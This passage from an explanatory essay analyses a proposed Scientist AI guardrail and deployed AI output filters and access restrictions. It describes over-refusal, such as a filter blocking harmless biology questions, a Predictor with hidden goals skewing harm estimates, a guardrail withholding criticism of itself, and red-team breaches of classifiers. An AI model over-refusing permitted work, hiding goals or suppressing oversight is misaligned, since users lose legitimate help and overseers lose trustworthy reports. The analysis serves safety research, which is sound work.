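The guardrail depends on the Predictor recognising a danger that may never have occurred. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring that future causes be of kinds that also operated in the past, so that a model can apply what it has learned to new events. For example, a new disease would still spread through contact between people, and an attacker would still need money and equipment. The guardrail is also given the hypothesis, so it only has to work out what people could do with the dangerous mechanism, not discover it.

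Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, the Predictor will very rarely make confident mistakes on the questions users actually ask. They accept that it may be overconfident about some unusual questions, and compare this to established scientific theories failing when experiments reach untested conditions. New hazardous hypotheses are likely to raise such unusual questions, so the Predictor may still be unreliable in judging them.

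The harm estimate may also depend on whether the Explainer proposes a dangerous use. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a mechanism has a dangerous use, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does and the system reveals the mechanism. This possibility alone adds one in a thousand to the estimate, enough for the system to withhold the answer under the rule. If the Explainer never proposes the dangerous use, the estimate may stay near one in a million. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to finding every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. A searcher can guess where to look, but can never be sure of having found them all.

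A developer could have the Explainer search for ways an answer might do harm. That would bring back part of the 2024 method, in which the guardrail looks for the most alarming theory that is still credible. The 2026 rule weights each theory by its probability, so the extra search need not make the guardrail as overcautious as it was under the 2024 method. A dangerous use with a posterior probability of one in a trillion would barely change the estimate.

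Records of past disclosures could mislead the Predictor too. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that make the same predictions as long as people record every harm correctly. In one, the variable for harm means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that somebody has recorded it. Accurate records can't show which theory a system has learned. With information hazards, however, the records are often incomplete, because an attacker rarely reports which article or answer was useful. The data may contain thousands of disclosures with no recorded harm, even if a few of them helped an attacker. A cautious guardrail would take both theories into account, but an average could favour the reassuring one.

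### What explanations and refusals give away

Suppose a doctor asks whether a vaccine will still work in five years, and the system gives a probability of 0.3. The number is fairly harmless, but the explanation trace might describe how the virus could escape the vaccine. Bengio and colleagues define the 2026 rule as a test of the release of a probability. A Scaffold that applied it only to the 0.3 could approve the answer and then attach a much more dangerous trace.

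The Scaffold could easily run a separate check on the trace. Bengio and colleagues describe the guardrail as predicting the harm from any candidate action, and showing a trace is one such action. If the check found the trace too harmful to show, the system could give the doctor only the number. The doctor would then have to trust the number without seeing the reasons for it. Traces are also supposed to help people detect a Predictor with hidden goals, so someone would still have to inspect the traces withheld from users.

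Refusals are harder to deal with because they can reveal something about the answer. The excess depends on the answer, so the rule may treat two versions of the same question differently. LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether an unspecified procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system returns "no prediction". If the procedure had been useless, the Predictor would have given it a probability near zero. Releasing that number would not have helped anyone make a toxin, so the system would probably have answered. A user who knows this can take the refusal as a sign that the procedure might work.

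This leak can even make the rule permit an answer. The Predictor models how people respond to abstention, so it can predict that a refusal will tip off an attacker. Suppose this raises the probability of catastrophe after a refusal from one in a million to one in 2,000, while the probability after a full answer is still one in a thousand. The excess falls from 6.9 to 0.69, below a threshold of 1, and the system releases the answer because the rule considers only how much more dangerous answering is than refusing.

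The paper's measure for the whole deployment does count the risk from informative refusals, because it compares the system with one that abstains from every question and so reveals nothing by refusing. Guardrail adequacy would therefore fail if informative refusals added too much risk. But the measure is a standard for judging the system, and it gives the Scaffold no rule for handling a particular question.

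A better approach is to decide whether to respond without using the true answer. The Scaffold could test several possible answers and abstain if releasing any of them would exceed the threshold. The system would then refuse the question about the toxin whether or not the procedure worked, so the user would learn only that the subject was sensitive. It would also refuse people who wanted to confirm that a procedure was harmless, such as a factory's safety officer.

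Random refusals would help less. If a system refused the one dangerous question in a set of 1,000 and also 10% of the harmless ones, an attacker would have to search through about 101 refusals instead of one, but about 100 harmless questions would go unanswered. An attacker who could repeat each question would soon notice which refusals were permanent, unless the system made the same random choice every time.

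### Research lost to caution

Most refusals would probably be mistakes, even with a fairly accurate guardrail. Suppose one question in 10,000 would yield a hazardous hypothesis, and the guardrail catches 99% of these but also blocks 1% of harmless answers. In a million questions, it would correctly withhold 99 answers and wrongly withhold about 10,000, so only about one refusal in 100 would be justified.

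To help prevent a catastrophe, the system would refuse 1% of harmless questions. These mistaken refusals would be concentrated in subjects such as virology and computer security, where dangerous questions look most like useful ones. A vaccine researcher might see several refusals a day, even if a historian never saw one.

Warnings have the same problem. According to LawZero, Bengio hopes to build a system that will "report its beliefs honestly, including about what might harm us". A statement that a vaccine could fail in a certain way is both a warning and a possible hint to an attacker. The 2026 rule handles this fairly well in principle, because its estimate covers both defenders and attackers. If the warning would prevent more epidemics than it would cause, the excess is zero and the system releases the warning.

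The circumstances of the request can also reduce the loss. Suppose giving the hazardous hypothesis to a single vetted laboratory would raise the risk of catastrophe only from 1 to 1.2 in a million. The excess would be 0.18, so the Scaffold would release the hypothesis to the laboratory under the same rule that withheld it from the public. The Scaffold would need reliable information about who was asking and how well they would protect the answer.

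Bengio and colleagues also suggest future work on separately estimating how wrong the Predictor's harm estimates are likely to be. The guardrail could then be strict where the Predictor is unreliable and more permissive elsewhere. Researchers in well-studied fields would benefit most. In a new field, where a theory sampler might be most valuable, the estimated error would be large and the guardrail would remain strict.

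### Who decides what counts as harm

The designers choose the harmful event, the threshold for each answer, and the total risk they will accept. Bengio and colleagues regard choosing the right harmful event as a difficult moral question, which they do not resolve. They say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A powerful agent trying to reach a goal without causing the defined harm may find a disaster that the definition does not cover.

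According to the Scientist AI proposals, the definition of harm doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Nothing in training rewards the Predictor for finding gaps in the definition. The designers can also write it in ordinary language, and the Predictor can take several readings into account. If it is unclear whether "serious epidemic" includes a disease of cattle, the harm estimate reflects both possibilities.

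This is a good reply about the Predictor, but users can also search for gaps in the list of harmful events. If the list covers epidemics and cyberattacks but not crop failures, the guardrail will release a hypothesis about destroying wheat. The user doesn't need to deceive anyone or break any safeguard, since the system is working as specified. A broader event, such as "many people die because of an answer", would close this gap, but its baseline probability would be higher, which would make the rule less sensitive. Designers could use both, with specific events to detect known dangers and a broad one to catch some of the rest.

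Strict thresholds can also weaken the safety theorem. If the designers reduce the total risk they will accept, more Predictors count as dangerous, and the upper bound on the probability that training produces one of them may rise. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off without recommending a particular balance. The mathematics does not rule out lenient thresholds, and a company under pressure to release a useful product would have an incentive to choose them.

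### Whether the guardrail is an agent

The guardrail predicts what will happen if the system answers, and withholds the answer if the result would be bad. It therefore chooses outputs for their effects on the world. Scientist AI was supposed to be safe because it does not choose outputs this way. By the definition used for the chess program, the complete system has a preference for futures without H.

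Bengio and colleagues accept that the guarded system is sensitive to consequences and say this is intentional. They respond that the preference sits in the Scaffold, ordinary code outside the training process, where people can read the rule, see which event it is meant to prevent, and change the threshold. A preference hidden among billions of learned parameters would be much harder to find or correct. Bengio and colleagues also require every Scaffold decision to follow explicit, audited criteria.

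The separation also limits how the system can learn from its mistakes. Suppose an answer gets past the guardrail and helps someone cause harm. Under consequence-invariant training, the developers may not penalise the Predictor for this, but they may record what happened as an observation and include it in the data for a later training run. The next Predictor can then learn, as it learns any other fact, that such answers are dangerous.

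The guardrail also has far less power than most agents. It can release or withhold an answer, but it can't write a more persuasive one, contact anyone or make a plan. A hidden goal in the Predictor could still influence these decisions by distorting the harm estimates. Reading the Scaffold's code would not reveal this, because the code would correctly apply the rule to false numbers. Bengio and colleagues instead rely on the argument that consequence-invariant training rarely produces a Predictor with a hidden goal.

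Even when its probability estimates are honest, a guardrail that withholds answers can block criticism of itself. Suppose the operators ask whether the guardrail is too strict. An honest "yes" might lead them to relax it, which would make the harmful event slightly more likely, so a sensitive enough guardrail would withhold the answer. This could happen even if no part of the system were trying to protect itself. The operators can avoid the problem by putting such questions to the Predictor directly, without the guardrail, but only if they realise that a withheld answer may be a criticism of the guardrail.

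## How well deployed output filters and restricted access have worked

LawZero has not yet published results from using a Scientist AI guardrail to screen new hypotheses. The closest evidence comes from the filters that AI companies run on their chatbots and from programmes that reserve the most capable models for vetted users. A Scientist AI guardrail may eventually work alongside such filters, since The Logic reports that LawZero hopes to build its method into the models of companies such as Cohere.

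### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic trains them on AI-written example conversations that illustrate a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow. The first version had one classifier for the user's question and another for the chatbot's answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 real ones. It also increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

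*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the classifier for questions with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. A theory sampler's filter would have to do the same, because an answer such as "0.9" means nothing without the hypothesis it refers to.

The researchers then reduced the computation needed by checking conversations in two stages. In the final version, a probe examines every conversation, and a larger classifier examines only the roughly 5.5% that the probe flags. The probe adds very little computation because it is a simple calculation on internal activity that the chatbot has already produced. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations for each word fragment, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

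To test each design, Anthropic invited people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a serious breach if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
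|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest success. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running a chatbot, the newest would add less than 1%.

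The improvement in security is less certain because there were so few breaches. If the newest design were no better than the older one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Testers also put different amounts of effort into each design. They spent about 1,700 hours on the newest, and the one successful strategy took 30 hours to find. No strategy worked against the newest design on all eight questions. Expert testers outside the main programme found strategies that worked broadly against the design with two exchange classifiers, although this required substantial effort and automated tools.

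A rate of 0.5 breaches per 100,000 attempts measures how often testers discovered a strategy, which is different from a miss rate because anyone who has a strategy can use it repeatedly. Another test by Cunningham and colleagues comes closer to measuring a miss rate. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information, the best probe alone let harmful answers through about 1.4% of the time. Adding a small separate classifier lowered this substantially. These were deliberate attempts to evade a filter, so ordinary questions should be easier to screen, but 1.4% is still far above the one in 10,000 needed in the earlier example of a deployment answering a million queries.

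The probe and the separate classifier worked well together because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, even though the probe and classifier had learned from the same kind of data. This is encouraging for a safety case that relies on several checks, because it suggests that a developer can make checks more independent by giving them different information, in this case the model's internal activity as well as its words.

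The filter refused only 0.05% of all queries, and some of those refusals were justified, so the rate of mistaken refusals was even lower. The often-quoted fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. An average over all users is also a poor guide to how often the filter refused biologists. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

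Other companies use similar methods. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as checking only whether the content concerns biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first step that needed little computation quickly discarded most of the irrelevant parts of the images.

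### Blocking most of biology

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When its filter blocked a request, a weaker Claude model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 had looser safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. As an example of why precision is difficult, it notes that scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

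The filter made many mistakes at first. In a small test at a single point in time, an independent tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 a total of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and the filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics or philosophy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards interrupted roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries, and thought this acceptable because the practical alternative was to use the weaker model for everything.

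In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. This mostly helped medical staff and people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology. A theory sampler would be most useful in those three subjects.

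Blocking a whole subject avoids revealing which idea in it is dangerous, but if the subject is broad, it can also block a lot of harmless work, as Fable 5's launch showed.

Sending a request to a weaker model frustrates users less than refusing it, but it is only as safe as the weaker model. On cybersecurity tests, the filter triggered so consistently that the later Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older model that answered in its place. That is the intended result, as long as the older model can't do serious harm. A developer of theory samplers could do the same by sending sensitive questions to a system trained on filtered data. However, users can see when Fable 5 switches to another model, so a switch triggered by one dangerous answer would reveal as much as a refusal.

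### Cyber safeguards that favour defenders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more selective filter for cybersecurity. The filter lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that programmers write, because defenders usually have the source code and outside attackers often don't. It stops the model from looking for flaws in compiled programs, the versions that users run, because attackers do this more often. The filter also blocks some honest researchers who need to examine compiled programs.

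The filter flagged all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, then used about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests to try to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible failures, but Anthropic concluded that in all of them the model did only what its policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a documented feature. In 10 of the 11, the concern was the combined effect of the permitted answers.

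The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly in most other scientific work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, on a test of scientific tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer.

### Project Glasswing

Developers can filter a model's answers for all users or restrict who can use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair important software first. The restriction was meant to give them time to do so, because Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long.

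Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners using the model for defense had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable search.

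Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims. Mozilla's repairs show that a well-staffed organisation can act quickly, but Anthropic acknowledged that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. If software maintainers could fix 100 of these flaws a week, 10,000 would take almost two years. In that time, attackers with a comparable model could find many of the same flaws.

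A theory sampler that found hazardous hypotheses faster than defenders could respond would accumulate secrets, and each additional reader would make a leak more likely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced that the programme would admit about 150 more organisations, roughly quadrupling its size within two months.

The count of flaws shows how useful the model was to defenders, but not how well the restriction kept the model, or the flaws it found, from attackers. Judging the restriction would take evidence about leaks, stolen accounts and misuse by insiders, all of which are hard to detect.

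### Vetting researchers

Access programmes for biologists mostly vet organisations. In *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI announced a specialised model that was at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

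OpenAI has a separate tier for its general models. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, it asks applicants about their organisation and what they plan to do. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it describes another programme, which considers an institution's biosafety and security before granting access, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers.

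Anthropic has similar programmes for life scientists and security teams. By default it also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Monitoring matters because vetting happens before anyone knows what a user will ask.

Vetting mainly addresses one of the four conditions for harm, the reader's willingness to misuse the answer. It does not make readers less able to misuse it, and it selects people with laboratories, money and training. Suppose that one in a million members of the public would want to misuse a certain hypothesis, but only one in 100 of those could carry it out. Suppose also that a programme has 10,000 approved users, all of whom could carry it out. If they were as likely as the public to want to misuse it, each would pose 100 times the risk of a member of the public. The programme would still be much safer overall than a service with a billion users,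 because it has so few readers.

Access also depends on governments. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 temporarily because of export controls, and restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that in August the company was working with the government on access for life scientists and had just enrolled its first participants. At such an early stage, a lack of known misuse would be weak evidence that the vetting works. A fair assessment would require data on how many unsuitable applicants got in, how often approved users broke the rules, and how much good research the programme turned away.

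### New examples and new kinds of danger

Deployed filters show that a company can check every answer at a tolerable cost, but they have encountered few new biological hazards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, partly because it has few original ideas and poor scientific judgement. Testers found that the model kept returning to the same design however they asked. A filter on such a model therefore has few chances to miss a new biological hazard.

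Cybersecurity offers better evidence, because the flaws that AI models find in up-to-date software are often new. A filter can detect the search for flaws in a compiled program without prior examples of the particular flaw. The same approach would work for a theory sampler whenever the danger is clear from the question. For example, a filter could detect a request to explain what makes a known virus spread, even if the explanation is new.

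An output filter would fail when both the question and the answer look ordinary. For example, a scientist might ask what explains some odd measurements of a soil bacterium, and the correct explanation might also show how to destroy a major crop. The filter's rules and training examples may not include anything similar. The Scientist AI guardrail is supposed to handle such cases by predicting what people could do with the explanation. Success at recognising familiar dangers is not evidence that a system can make this prediction.

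Checking in two stages could make the problem worse. The newest Constitutional Classifiers use little compute because they skip the larger classifier for about 94% of conversations. If the first stage of a hypothesis guardrail checked only for sensitive subjects, it would pass the hypothesis about the soil bacterium without triggering the prediction of harm, which takes more compute. A developer could use more compute to check hypotheses that the system rates as new, even when their subject seems harmless.

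### Whether anyone can predict the hazard

The key ability is judging how dangerous a finding is before anyone has used it. Two benchmarks from July 2026 test related abilities. One of them, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), sorts biological topics into three sets: a very narrow set with catastrophic potential, biomedical research that could be misused, and a broad set of harmless and beneficial biology. Some AI models freely gave out high-risk information, while others refused harmless questions. The benchmark measures whether a model follows a boundary that people have already drawn, but a new hypothesis may not fall clearly on either side.

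*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) comes closer because its 107 evaluations cover how AI agents assess biosecurity risks, and it considers performance together with alignment. Only two example evaluations are public, since the full set could be sensitive. The benchmark can't show how accurate a hypothesis guardrail would be, because an agent that assesses risks well on prepared tasks might still misjudge an unpublished finding.

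Human experts may not provide a reliable standard either. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them develop catastrophic scenarios, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Each expert worked on their own scenarios, but a gap this large still makes a single expert's rating hard to rely on. Experts can also disagree after reading the same manuscript, as the US biosecurity board did over one of the H5N1 papers.

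The same tests cast doubt on current AI models as judges. Mythos 5.1 often overstated what a design could achieve and dismissed practical obstacles, then readily reversed its assessment when an expert objected. Anthropic thinks the problem may be worse in the test version, which had its safety training removed. A guardrail built on a model with this weakness could give different estimates of harm depending on how someone framed the question.

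### Testing a hypothesis guardrail directly

A direct test would present the guardrail with hypotheses whose danger was not described in any text available to it, record its estimates of harm, and compare those estimates with what people later learned. The most useful results would be the share of hazardous hypotheses it missed, the share of harmless ones it blocked, and whether its estimates were calibrated.

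Software is the best place to start, because the outcome is often easy to check. ExploitGym, a benchmark in Anthropic's system card, contains 869 real software flaws and tests whether AI agents can turn each one into a working attack in an isolated environment. Researchers could test a guardrail on a similar set of unpublished flaws by having it estimate an attacker's chance of success with each flaw before the agents try. This would show whether the guardrail could predict consequences at all, though it would test only whether a finding was usable, not whether anyone would want to use it.

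Because researchers can't test biological hazards by letting people try to misuse them, they could instead train a system on data from before a past discovery, then ask it to judge how dangerous that discovery is. The test cases should include both findings that remained worrying and false alarms, such as the botulinum toxin that turned out to respond to an existing antitoxin. Several experts should rate each finding separately before discussing it, so their agreement can be measured. Today's chatbots would be unsuitable for this test because their training data already include how the famous cases turned out.

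The small number of cases limits what such a test could prove. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of hazardous hypotheses, a guardrail would have to catch 300 in a row, and there may not be 300 clear historical examples. Automated grading can't easily make up for the shortage. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biological tests because it increasingly doubts that a high score means a design would work in practice.

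A smaller test could still compare the guardrail with a simple filter that blocks whole subjects. On a set of virology hypotheses, the simple filter would block every one, hazardous or not. The guardrail would be worth the extra resources if it caught nearly as many hazards while letting most of the harmless research through. The set should also include hazards from subjects nobody thought to block, because the simple filter would always miss them.
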